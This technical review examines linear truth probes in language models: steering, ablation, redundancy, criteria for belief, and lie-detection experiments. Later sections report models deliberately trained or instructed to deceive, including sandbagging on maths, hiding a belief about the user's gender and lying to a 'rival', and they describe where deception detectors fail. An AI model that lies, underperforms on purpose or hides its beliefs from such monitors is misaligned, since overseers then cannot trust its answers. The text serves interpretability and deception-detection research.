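The claim that cheap directions are more causal than fitted ones comes from a steering experiment by Marks and Tegmark. Their prompts give the model two statements about Spanish words, one labeled "TRUE" and one labeled "FALSE", then a third statement to judge, such as that "silla" means "neighbor". They add a direction built from other statements, such as those about cities, to the activations at the end of the third statement. They scale the added vector, θ, so that adding it to the average activation for false training statements gives the same probe score as the average activation for true ones.

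To measure the effect, they use the gap between the model's two answer probabilities:

G = P(TRUE) − P(FALSE).

If G_true and G_false are the average gaps for true and false statements without steering, and G_steered is the average for false statements after adding θ, the normalised indirect effect is

(G_steered − G_false) / (G_true − G_false).

Suppose G_true is 0.8, G_false is −0.6 and steering raises the gap for false statements to 0.5. The effect is then (0.5 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6), or 0.79. An effect of 0 means steering did not change the gap, and an effect of 1 means the model labels false statements as true with the same confidence as true ones. The effect can exceed 1, or fall below 0 if steering lowers the gap.

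To make the model treat true statements as false, they subtract θ and swap the roles of the two classes. If this lowers the gap for true statements from 0.8 to −0.46, the effect is (−0.46 − 0.8) / (−0.6 − 0.8), or 0.90. The gaps are averages, so an effect of 0.5 could mean that every answer moved halfway, or that half of them moved all the way and the rest did not move.

### The results on two models

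Each cell below gives the effect on false statements and then the effect on true ones.

| Text used to build the direction | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.61, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.61, 0.96 | 0.67, 1.01 |
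| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.54, 1.02 | 0.66, 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.46 | 0.68, 0.27 |

On LLaMA-2-13B, the mean difference had a much larger effect than logistic regression, whichever statements the researchers used. On LLaMA-2-70B, this advantage nearly vanished. In six of the eight comparisons based on true and false statements, the two methods' effects were within 0.10 of each other, and logistic regression had the larger effect in two of those six. The evidence that the mean difference is more causal therefore comes mainly from the smaller model.

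More accurate probes didn't always steer the model better. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements, but on the 13B model it cut the mean difference's effect on false statements from 0.71 to 0.26, which surprised Marks and Tegmark. This is possibly because the 13B model separates true from false in opposite directions for the two kinds of statement, so their mean differences partly cancel and leave a short θ.

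The last row matters most for interpreting the others. It comes from nonfactual text that ends in either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. Probes trained on this text do worse than chance on statements where truth and probability are anticorrelated. Yet on the 13B model, the mean difference direction from this text steered better than logistic regression trained on any of the sets of true and false statements. In the Spanish statements used for testing, truth and log probability correlate at 0.95, so a direction for plausible text might change the model's verdict as effectively as a direction for truth would. A large effect shows that moving along a direction changes the answer, but not which concept the direction represents.

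Negated Spanish statements would make a better test, because their truth and log probability correlate at −0.89. The comparison also needs a random direction of the same length as θ, to show how much of the effect would come from a shift of that size in any direction.

### Why a mean difference steers well

For a mean difference, θ is simply δ, and adding δ to the average false activation gives exactly the average true one. If a later step in the model takes the dot product of the activation with some vector r, then

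r·(μ₀ + δ) = r·μ₁,

whatever r is. So δ produces the full change for every linear step that comes next.

A logistic-regression direction w guarantees this only for a step that reads along w. Its scaled vector is

θ = (w·δ / ‖w‖²) w,

and the length of θ is the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between w and δ. The logistic-regression push is therefore shorter unless the two directions coincide.

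In the earlier two-dimensional example, δ is (2, 0) and the ideal classifier's direction is (4, −3). The scaled vector is (1.28, −0.96), with a length of 1.6. If the model reads only the first coordinate, adding δ changes its result by 2 and adding the scaled vector changes it by 1.28, which is 64% as much. This ratio is the square of 0.8, the cosine of the angle between δ and the classifier's direction. Mehrafarin and Konstas found a median cosine of 0.30 between their probes' weights and patterns on a Llama model, which would give a ratio of 9%. Logistic regression's weak steering on the 13B model may therefore reflect a small shift as well as a poor direction.

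The same algebra explains why δ is not specific to truth. If the true training statements are also more familiar or more probable than the false ones, δ moves those features too, and any of them might change the answer. But the algebra guarantees nothing about statements of a different kind, so when a direction built from statements about cities changes verdicts on Spanish words, the two subjects must share something that the model uses, although it may not be truth.

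A 2023 project, *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, gives every direction the same length. Its data are pairs of sentences, one describing a more pleasant situation than the other. The researchers added each direction to the activations of Llama-2-7b-chat as it continued a sentence, subtracted it in a second run, and used a separate classifier to check which continuation was more positive. Logistic regression classified the pairs most accurately, at about 83%, but steered significantly worse than the other methods in later layers, so differences in length don't fully explain why some directions steer worse than others.

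The researchers suggest that logistic regression relied on spurious correlations that later layers don't use. But its direction could also steer badly without relying on spurious correlations. The direction (4, −3) subtracts the second coordinate to cancel noise. This helps to classify activations, but when we add the direction to them, part of the change is wasted on the second coordinate.

A direction with a large average effect can still fail on individual examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examined 36 behaviours in the same Llama model and found that steering was more reliable when the training examples were better separated along δ, which a researcher can check before steering. The thesis also compared seven ways of wording the training prompts. The wordings gave noticeably different directions for the same behaviour, but these steered about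 equally well. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a researcher has found the one direction the model uses.

Steering can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose the answer depends on the sum of two coordinates, but only the first varies in ordinary text. Adding a large number to the second will still change the answer. *Refit the Probe* cites work by Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which interventions changed a model's output through a dormant pathway of this kind.

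### Removing a direction

Ablation subtracts the part of an activation h that lies along a direction ŵ of length one:

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ.

For h = (3, 1) and ŵ = (0.8, −0.6), the score is 1.8, and h′ is (1.56, 2.08), which has a score of zero.

Removing the direction sets a statement's score to 0, which isn't necessarily neutral. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put interventions on a common scale by comparing each statement with a matched partner of the opposite truth value. A statement's own score is +1 on this scale, its partner's is −1 and the midpoint is 0. Suppose a true statement scores 5 and its false partner scores 3. Removing the direction gives both a score of 0, which is −4 on the scale for the true statement and +4 for the false one. This removes the difference between them but also pushes both far towards "false". Setting both scores to 4, their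 midpoint, would remove the difference without that push.

Ablation also needs a positive control to show that it removes what it should. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) took 116 prompts that a model already answered truthfully and removed the direction of the correct answer's token. After this, 99 of the answers no longer contained the truth, compared with 3 when the researchers removed a random direction of the same length. They present this as a check on the method, not a finding about the model.

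Removing a random direction is a control for general damage to the model. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), this changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions in one test and 44 of 50 in another, but the behaviour under study remained. Counting changed outputs would have been misleading, so a researcher has to measure the behaviour that the tested direction is meant to control.

The same study gives a practical reason to ablate the mean difference, δ, rather than a fitted direction. When the researchers computed δ separately from two halves of 100 items, the two versions had a cosine of 0.82. A penalised linear fit was about as accurate, but its two versions had a cosine of only 0.29. With so few examples, the result of ablating the fitted direction could depend heavily on which half the researchers used.

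### Which parts of a truth direction matter

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) apply ablation to a truth probe. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging factual statements, and extracted Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction from its layer 20 activations. This direction, which has no settings to tune, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

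They set logistic regression aside because its direction depended too much on the penalty. To study a direction's parts, they used a sparse autoencoder that breaks activations down into 16,384 features, and listed the 30 features with the most weight in each probe. A probe with C = 1 shared about 23 of its 30 features with an unpenalised probe. Strengthening the penalty reduced the overlap to about 18 at C = 0.1 and only about 4 at C = 0.01, while training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00. This dependence on the penalty is a good reason to prefer a direction that can be computed without choosing any settings when the aim is to explain a model, but it doesn't show which probe classifies better.

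Removing the whole truth direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers. The researchers then removed sets of 16 features, chosen in different ways:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both of the next two rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
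| Most influential according to gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features most closely aligned with the probe had a modest effect on the answers, even though it shifted the probe's own score three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings. Alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is, and a feature that is nearly always zero can't affect much. Removing features selected for both alignment and activity changed almost as many answers as removing the whole direction. The paper's title therefore overstates its main result. The probe's direction affected the model's answers, but the probe's weights alone were a poor guide to which features were responsible.

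The changes were also mostly from "True" to "False". In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 of the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers this way and only 4 the other way. The model had originally answered "True" 710 times, so the rates of change, 12% and 4%, differ less than the counts. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the intervention didn't make the model honest. If about half the statements were true, a model that says "True" 89% of the time can't be relying heavily on their truth, which limits how many answers any ablation of a truth direction could change.

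### What a negative result can't rule out

If removing a direction doesn't change the model's behavior, the model may still use the information, because it may have another copy. *Refit the Probe* gives a minimal example. A model stores a yes-no value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new probe and the model can both still read y from the second coordinate.

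The study found this pattern in small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets nest. Each time the researcher removed a probe's direction, a new probe was almost as accurate as the original. He then kept removing directions until no linear probe could do better than chance, and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. Removing the full set lowered two pretrained models' accuracy by 71% and 89% relative to the original, while removing random directions lowered it by under 3%. In one case, removing a single direction had lowered accuracy by just 0.02%, but removing the full set eliminated nearly all of it.

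Removing a mean difference handles this kind of copy better than removing a fitted direction. If y is +1 or −1, the class averages in the example are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their difference, δ, is (2, 2), and removing that direction leaves (0, 0) for both values of y. By the equal-means theorem, no linear probe can then use what remains to predict y, however many linear copies there are.

*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* observed the difference in practice by removing each direction and then training a new classifier on separate data. Removing logistic regression's direction made no visible difference to the new classifier's accuracy, whereas removing δ worked about as well as LEACE, a method designed for erasing concepts. With both δ and LEACE, accuracy stayed somewhat above 50%, because a mean difference estimated from one sample doesn't exactly match the next. A new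 classifier can test only whether the information is still available, not whether the model was using it. The researchers nevertheless treat successful removal as evidence that a direction is necessary for the model's understanding of the concept.

A mean difference also has to come from the same kind of data as the behavioural test. Suppose truth moves activations by (1, 0), but in the training data another feature always accompanies it and adds (0, 3). The mean difference δ is then (1, 3). On new statements where the other feature doesn't vary, true and false activations differ by (1, 0), and projecting out δ changes that difference to (0.9, −0.3). If the model uses the first coordinate, 90% of the difference there remains. A probe refitted on the test data after the ablation would detect the remaining difference.

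Refitting a linear probe at the same layer and token can miss copies of the information, because the model may hold them in a nonlinear form or at another token. In a statement about Chicago, for example, later layers can still read the activations for the city and the country and recompute the answer. A researcher who ablates at the layer where her probe works best may also be intervening after the model has used the information. In the pretrained models in *Refit the Probe*, the variable was easiest to read several layers after the point where removing a direction did the most damage.

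Later parts of the model can also offset an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues studied true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each, one or two neurons carried slightly over half of the model's preference for the right answer. Of the 81 directions the researchers measured in later components, 52 acted as counterweights, meaning that their contribution moved in the opposite direction to the neurons' signal. Suppose the neurons add 6 to the score for the right answer and a counterweight subtracts 2, for a total of 4. If the counterweight adds 1 once the neurons' signal is removed, the score falls by only 3, and the neurons look half as important as they are. The researchers argue that the counterweights are always present and don't switch on in response to damage. If so, a researcher could correct for them by measuring their contributions at several strengths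 of intervention. The 81 directions were chosen for their links to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical.

### A persona that moves the probe and the answer

These limits matter for an experiment in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026). Ghosh asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to play a European scholar living in 1500. The models then called 41% to 89% of falsehoods from that period true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. Their truth-probe scores for these statements also moved towards "true", so the probes seemed to explain the answers.

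Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. For example, if the persona raised the share of falsehoods called true from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction would leave that share at 57%. Ghosh also tried a truth probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when fine-tuning supplied the persona.

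A probe's score can correlate highly with the answer even if the probe's direction has little causal effect on it. Suppose the persona raises two coordinates of an activation, the probe reads only the first, and the answer depends only on the second. The score will then rise and fall with the answer, but removing the first coordinate won't change the answer. Ghosh gives a similar explanation, that some other feature at the answer position is responsible, though he is less confident about the mechanism than about the effect.

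Redundancy could produce the same results. If either feature is enough to make the model answer "true", removing the first changes nothing, even though the model uses it. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to find the second feature and remove each one separately, then both together. If the answer depends only on the second feature, removing that feature alone should cancel the persona's effect. If the two are redundant, the effect should disappear only when both are removed.

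The choice of statements also matters, because a persona might make the model more willing to call anything true. *When role playing do models believe what they say* controls for this by comparing two sets of statements on the same topics, all now considered false. People of the persona's era believed only one of the sets. If removing a direction lowers agreement with both sets equally, it has probably made the model less inclined to say "true" in general. If the direction carries the persona's beliefs, removing it should lower agreement mainly with the statements that the persona should accept.

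## What a probe score can say about a model's beliefs

A direction can separate true statements from false ones, and even change the model's answers, without representing what the model believes. The labels in a truth dataset record what the researcher knows to be true. Several other properties divide the statements the same way, so a probe could be detecting any of them.

### What the direction might track

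A truth direction might track whether a statement is true, whether the model takes it to be true, whether people commonly say it, whether a character the model is playing would say it, or whether the model is about to answer "true". The table shows these properties for a few statements, assuming a capable model that has learned one wrong fact, about the location of Bissau.

| Statement | True | Model takes it to be true | People commonly say it | A scholar in 1500 would say it | Model will answer "true" |
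|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Spain | no | no | no | no | no |
| Bissau is in Congo | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| People use only 10% of their brains | no | no | yes | no | no |
| The Sun goes round the Earth | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Paris is in France (model told to lie) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

All five properties agree on the first two statements, and many truth datasets consist almost entirely of statements like these. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that Marks and Tegmark chose some of their statements to be "uncontroversial, unambiguous, and simple". This makes the model likely to know the answers, but it also excludes statements on which the properties differ.

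Adding a few popular misconceptions to a test set barely changes the score of a probe that tracks what people say rather than what is true. If 5% of the false statements are misconceptions and people commonly say all the true ones, a probe that perfectly tracks what people say will rank the true statement higher in 95% of true-false pairs and tie in the rest, for an AUROC of 0.975. The researcher would have to score the misconceptions separately to notice that the probe doesn't track truth.

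A probe that perfectly detects what the model believes can score lower than one that detects something else. If the model's beliefs are all or nothing, and it is wrong about a tenth of the true statements and a tenth of the false ones, the perfect belief probe has an AUROC of 0.90 against the researcher's labels. The probe with the highest score may therefore not be the best measure of the model's beliefs.

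There is evidence that models represent some of these alternatives. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) gave models short stories and trained linear probes on each attention head. Probes on many heads could predict whether a statement was true from an all-knowing point of view. Probes on most heads were no better than a baseline at predicting whether the main character believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. In Ghosh's persona experiment, truth-probe scores changed with the persona. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) adds narrower candidates, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being true and believed by most Westerners.

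### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' argument that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. They say this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves it. Evolution favours reproduction, but it produced humans who track the truth about many things. Training on text could likewise produce a model that represents truth because doing so improves its predictions.

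Whether a model has beliefs is an empirical question, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for answering it: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. They think it isn't helpful to say that a model has beliefs if nothing in it meets the conditions reasonably well.

**Accuracy.** The beliefs a probe detects should mostly be true on questions the model ought to get right, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. A cheap direction and some labelled statements are enough to test this if beliefs are all or nothing. If they come in degrees, the probe has to produce sensible probabilities, which AUROC can't test. For example, a probe that assigns 0.51 to every true statement and 0.49 to every false one has an AUROC of 1, but its average squared error is 0.24, hardly better than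 the 0.25 from assigning 0.5 to every statement.

Accuracy can't identify belief by itself, because testing it requires settled questions, and on those the rival properties tend to coincide with truth.

Beliefs should be coherent. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9 and "Proust was a French author" 0.8, it should give the two joined by "and" a probability between 0.7 and 0.8. It should also give the same probability to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Once a researcher has turned a cheap direction's scores into probabilities, she can run these checks without any more truth labels. But a probe could also pass by tracking something other than the model's beliefs, such as what most Westerners believe, which may be about as coherent.

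Schouten and colleagues tested a related kind of coherence with several probes, including the mass-mean probe. They gave models a premise followed by a conclusion. For example, the premise might be that four children are playing in some water, and the conclusion that the children are wet. The premise should raise the probability of the conclusion, while an unrelated premise should not change it. To compare probes, they calculated each probe's error by dividing the change caused by the unrelated premise by the change caused by the relevant one. If the relevant premise raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 and an unrelated one raises it to 0.7, the error is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5.

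The probes generally responded to relevant premises, but irrelevant ones often changed their scores too. When the text calls a premise incorrect, a model could accept what the text says or rely on its own view of the premise, so it is unclear which view the probe is reading. Schouten and colleagues measure how far the probes depart from each pattern, and no probe that responds to premises can have zero error on both.

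**Uniformity** requires that the same way of reading beliefs work on every subject. If a model used one direction for all subjects but reversed its sign for some, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as more than one way. A researcher can test uniformity by computing a direction on one subject and applying it to others, which requires labels for each. The transfer failures described earlier count against uniformity, but they could occur either because the model lacks a single representation of truth or because the researcher's training data failed to isolate the one it has.

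Herrmann and Levinstein include this condition mainly for practical reasons. A model could track truth differently in each subject and still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could then read its beliefs on a new subject.

**Use.** The model should use the representation as one would use a belief. Steering a model's answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE" is some evidence of this, but Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more demanding test. In their example, a prompt says that it is raining and offers an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. The researcher shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" along the probe's direction towards falsehood. If that direction represents belief, the model should now recommend the newspaper.

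A difference of means is a convenient direction to push a model's activations along, for the reasons given in the previous section. But the researcher also needs to know the model's goal, because a model would use the same belief about umbrellas differently if its goal were to deceive rather than to help.

### The case that large models meet the conditions

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) make the strongest case so far in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, an ACL paper. They applied all four conditions to models that generate text one token at a time. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the full activation passed from layer to layer and on the outputs of single attention heads.

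Mendozza and Søgaard found that large models are strongly sensitive to truth (accuracy). Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did (use), and training on diverse data gave truth directions that were consistent across subjects (uniformity). Coherence, which they measured with calibrated probes and by testing probes across datasets, was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. They conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalist accounts define a belief by the role it plays, whatever the system is made of.

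The moderate coherence could come from a fault in the models or in the probes. Humans aren't perfectly coherent either, so Herrmann and Levinstein require only enough coherence to make it useful to talk about beliefs. A probe that partly tracks how strongly words are associated will give high scores to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", even if the model's beliefs are consistent. Improving the probe would then raise the measured coherence without any change to the model.

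The result on uniformity also depends on diverse training data. Like a probe trained on several kinds of lie, a probe trained on several subjects may be a compromise between separate directions. A probe that works on a subject it wasn't trained on is therefore better evidence of uniformity.

Levinstein and Herrmann objected to this kind of probing in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025, first released in 2023). They tested CCS and neural-network probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on factual statements without negations. When they added negated statements about common facts, the accuracy of the neural-network probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. It stayed low even after they trained the probes on other negated statements.

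Mendozza and Søgaard's results partly answer this empirical objection, since they show that training on diverse data can produce directions that work across subjects. Levinstein and Herrmann also raised a conceptual objection, which is harder to answer. Adding negations to a dataset doesn't separate truth from what most experts accept, and a probe for either could be accurate, coherent and uniform. Steering might not separate them either, because a model could rely on expert opinion when generating text. Researchers need cases where the two differ, such as a prompt that gives the model good evidence against an accepted view.

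### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

A model may also have no view on a statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, sort statements into three classes by how strongly the model's own knowledge supports them. They choose a threshold above one half, such as 0.8. A statement is true for the model if its support reaches the threshold, false if the support for its negation does, and neither if both fall short.

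Most truth probes classify statements only as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested a mean-difference probe on statements such as "Yabury is located in the Southern Zbemaku", which names two invented places. The probe gave high scores to these statements and to unfinished ones such as "Boston is in". They conclude that the mean difference at best captures something that correlates with truth.

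For example, suppose the average activations are (2, 0) for true statements, (−2, 0) for false ones and (1, 3) for statements about invented places. The difference between the true and false means, δ, is (4, 0). The dot product with δ is 8 for the true average, −8 for the false average and 4 for the invented-place average, so a probe with a threshold of zero labels most statements about invented places true. The second coordinate would identify these statements, but δ is zero in that coordinate. A logistic regression trained only on true and false statements could make the same mistake.

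Their remedy is to train three linear probes, each of which separates one class (true, false or neither) from the other two. The method selects the tokens with the strongest signal from anywhere in a statement. It also sets aside training examples with a weak signal, because the model may not know those facts. A final step uses separate labelled data to decide when the probe should abstain, aiming to include the right class 90% of the time.

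They tested the method on 16 models, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They report that the models carry a third signal, distinct from those for true and false, and that the signals for truth and falsehood aren't always opposites. A single direction can't represent this, because any statement that scores lower for truth scores higher for falsehood. But a researcher with examples of all three classes could compute a separate difference-of-means direction for each class against the rest, so this doesn't rule out cheap directions.

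Many of the "neither" statements use invented words, such as "Staakess", which weakens the evidence for the third signal because a probe could identify those statements by their unfamiliar names. Statements about real but obscure places would better test whether the probe detects a lack of knowledge.

### When labels can't separate truth from the instructed answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examines a case in which two candidates have identical training labels. In the paper's game, a prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and an ally or a rival asks for its value. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival.

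| Speaker | Secret bit | Instructed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the secret bit using only conversations with allies, because she trusts the model to be honest in them. In these conversations the secret bit always equals the instructed answer, so a probe for the instructed answer would be trained on the same activations and labels and would end up with the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

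With rivals, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the secret bit, so a probe with an AUROC of A for the secret bit must have an AUROC of 1 − A for the instructed answer. For example, an AUROC of 0.1 for the secret bit means an AUROC of 0.9 for the instructed answer. We therefore can't conclude from the 0.1 alone that the model had stopped representing the truth.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by rewarding honest answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until it answered every rival falsely. The model replied with one of two letters, whose meanings changed in every trial, so the probe couldn't succeed just by reading which letter came next. At the final layer, a probe trained only on allies averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit in conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000. The secret bit was therefore still readable, but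 the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels, because the second probe also had about twice as many training examples and labelled conversations with rivals.

The ally-trained probe also scored 1.000 at earlier layers, but in one of the three training runs its score fell to 0.354 by layer 26 of 42 and was zero from layer 29 onward. This fits Mallen and colleagues' finding that probes trained on truthful prompts transfer better in the middle layers.

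Aliasing doesn't always make a probe follow the instructed answer. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. On one version, two probes were both perfect on conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals the probe trained on that version scored 0.080 and the probe trained on another scored 0.986. A researcher with only the ally data could not have known which probe to trust.

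### Does difference-in-means escape the problem?

Jayabahu's main experiments used logistic regression, but a difference of means would have the same problem because it uses the same labels. The two-direction model of negated statements applies here too, with the speaker taking the place of the word "not". If the instructed answer moves the activations further than the secret bit does, a difference of means computed from ally conversations will rank rival conversations backwards. As with negation, one method may fail where the other works, but we can't tell which from the ally data.

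If half the conversations in each class involve rivals, the instructed answer cancels out of the mean difference. The mean difference would then be zero if the activations contained only the instructed answer and the speaker's role, each along its own direction. A balanced mixture is therefore a good test, but it requires labelled examples of deception, which an operator may not have.

Many deception probes use a different design, in which the labels record whether the prompt told the model to be honest or to deceive. A researcher who uses these labels to detect lying should check how often they match what the model does. With equal numbers of each instruction, in cases where the deceptive one calls for a lie, the rate of agreement is

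½ × [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to deceive].

Llama-3.1-8B lied in 11.8% of trials without an instruction to lie and 68.8% of trials with one, so the label for whether it lied matched the label for whether it was told to lie 78.5% of the time. For two other models the labels always matched, so those trials can't show whether a probe detects lying or the instruction to lie. If the labels match 95% of the time, a researcher needs about 500 trials to get 25 in which they differ.

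Recovering the secret bit still doesn't establish belief, because the prompt states the bit and the probe may only be detecting a copy of it. In another version of the game, an instructed Gemma-2-9B had to compute the bit by comparing two numbers. The mixed probe then did no better than chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against copying, but that model deceived rivals only about half the time.

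In the original game, steering an instructed Gemma model along the mixed probe's direction affected its answers less than steering it along the ally-trained probe's direction, although the mixed probe predicted the secret bit better.

### Models trained to hold hidden beliefs

In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a study of lie detectors by Cooney and colleagues, who took unusual care to check that their models were lying. They count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green might be lying, might have come to believe it, or might have learned the reply as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of openly available models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

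The first experiments tested lies that models tell on instruction. They covered 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and used about 5,000 examples based on trivia questions. The examples included only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

They then trained 13 models with seven kinds of hidden behaviour. Some believed that the user was a woman, or a man, and denied knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately did badly at maths questions in English, or invented academic citations. All 13 came from two closely related Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers kept only responses whose reasoning showed a clear sign of the hidden belief.

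They also checked two of the three families on unfamiliar tasks. One task was to translate into French a sentence about going to a bakery, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. On tasks like this, the models with a belief about gender acted on it 60% of the time when trained from one base model and 78% when trained from the other. The models that underperformed at maths mentioned doing so in their reasoning on 94% of unfamiliar questions.

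Two of the detectors were activation probes. One was trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. The other used the activation at the point where the model answered yes or no when asked whether it had just lied. A third detector used the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions. The table gives the median results of these three detectors for instructed lies and for the trained models.

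| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The researchers' search for the best probe included logistic regression, a small neural network and difference-in-means, which takes little compute to find. They don't report the drop separately for each method.

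Part of the drop comes from the threshold, which was set so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary responses. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread, the highest balanced accuracy possible with an AUROC of 0.75 is 0.68. The "Did you lie?" probe came close to this, but the instruction-pair probe, with the same AUROC, reached only 0.52. This suggests that roughly half of the instruction-pair probe's drop came from a threshold that no longer suited the data. Choosing a better threshold would require labelled examples from the trained models, and even 0.68 would be a poor result.

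The two probes also seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues produced the hidden belief about gender with a prompt instead of training, the instruction-pair probe was still near chance, so it probably can't detect this kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that training the belief into the model made it harder to detect.

The fourth detector, the language model GPT-5.5 Pro, read the transcript, including the reasoning. It kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, but the selection of examples favoured it. Suppose a hidden belief appears in the written reasoning half the time, and a detector catches every such case and none of the others. It would catch half of all the lies, but if researchers keep only the cases where the belief is visible, it will seem to catch all of them. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They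 also point out that proving a model is lying requires some method of detecting the lie, so any verified test set leaves out the lies that no method can find.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for a lie detector. It can be part of a wider audit, where even a moderate signal can help, or it can be used to support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a dangerous goal" with at least 95% confidence. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking that a model is equally likely to be lying or honest, and her detector is right 65% of the time in either case. If it detects no lie, her confidence that the model is honest rises only to 65%. Even on instructed lies, the best probe-style detector for GLM 5.1, one of the more capable models, had a balanced accuracy of 0.91. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about belief but may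 still be useful in audits.

These results may not hold for models that learn to deceive in other ways. The researchers recorded how a prompted model behaved and then trained it to behave that way without the prompt, so its lies may still resemble instructed ones. They also didn't train any model to evade the detectors.

### A logical limit on truth probes

Jansma (2026) argues in *Truth is not a direction* that no probe can capture truth completely. The argument adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain a complete definition of its own truth. For example, no probe can correctly score the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe outputs FALSE, the sentence is true, and if it outputs TRUE, the sentence is false.

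Jansma tried this on Qwen3.5-4B with a difference-of-means probe. After training on 120 sentences, the probe was 94% accurate on 36 others. It gave erratic scores to the paradoxical sentences but correctly scored "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone didn't make its scores erratic. Jansma describes the experiment as a small illustration, and the argument doesn't depend on it.

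Allowing scores between 0 and 1 only partly resolves the liar paradox. If "This sentence is not true" has a score of x, it should also have a score of 1 − x, which works if x = 0.5. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" brings the paradox back, because any score below 0.5 makes the sentence true, so its score should be high, and any other score makes it false, so its score should be low.

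The argument establishes a limit on probes for truth, but not on probes for belief. A belief probe has to match what the model believes, and the model can be wrong. Suppose the model believes the paradoxical sentence and a belief probe outputs TRUE. The sentence is then false, so the model has a false belief, and the probe's output matches that belief. This leads to a contradiction only if we also assume that the model is always right about what the probe will output.

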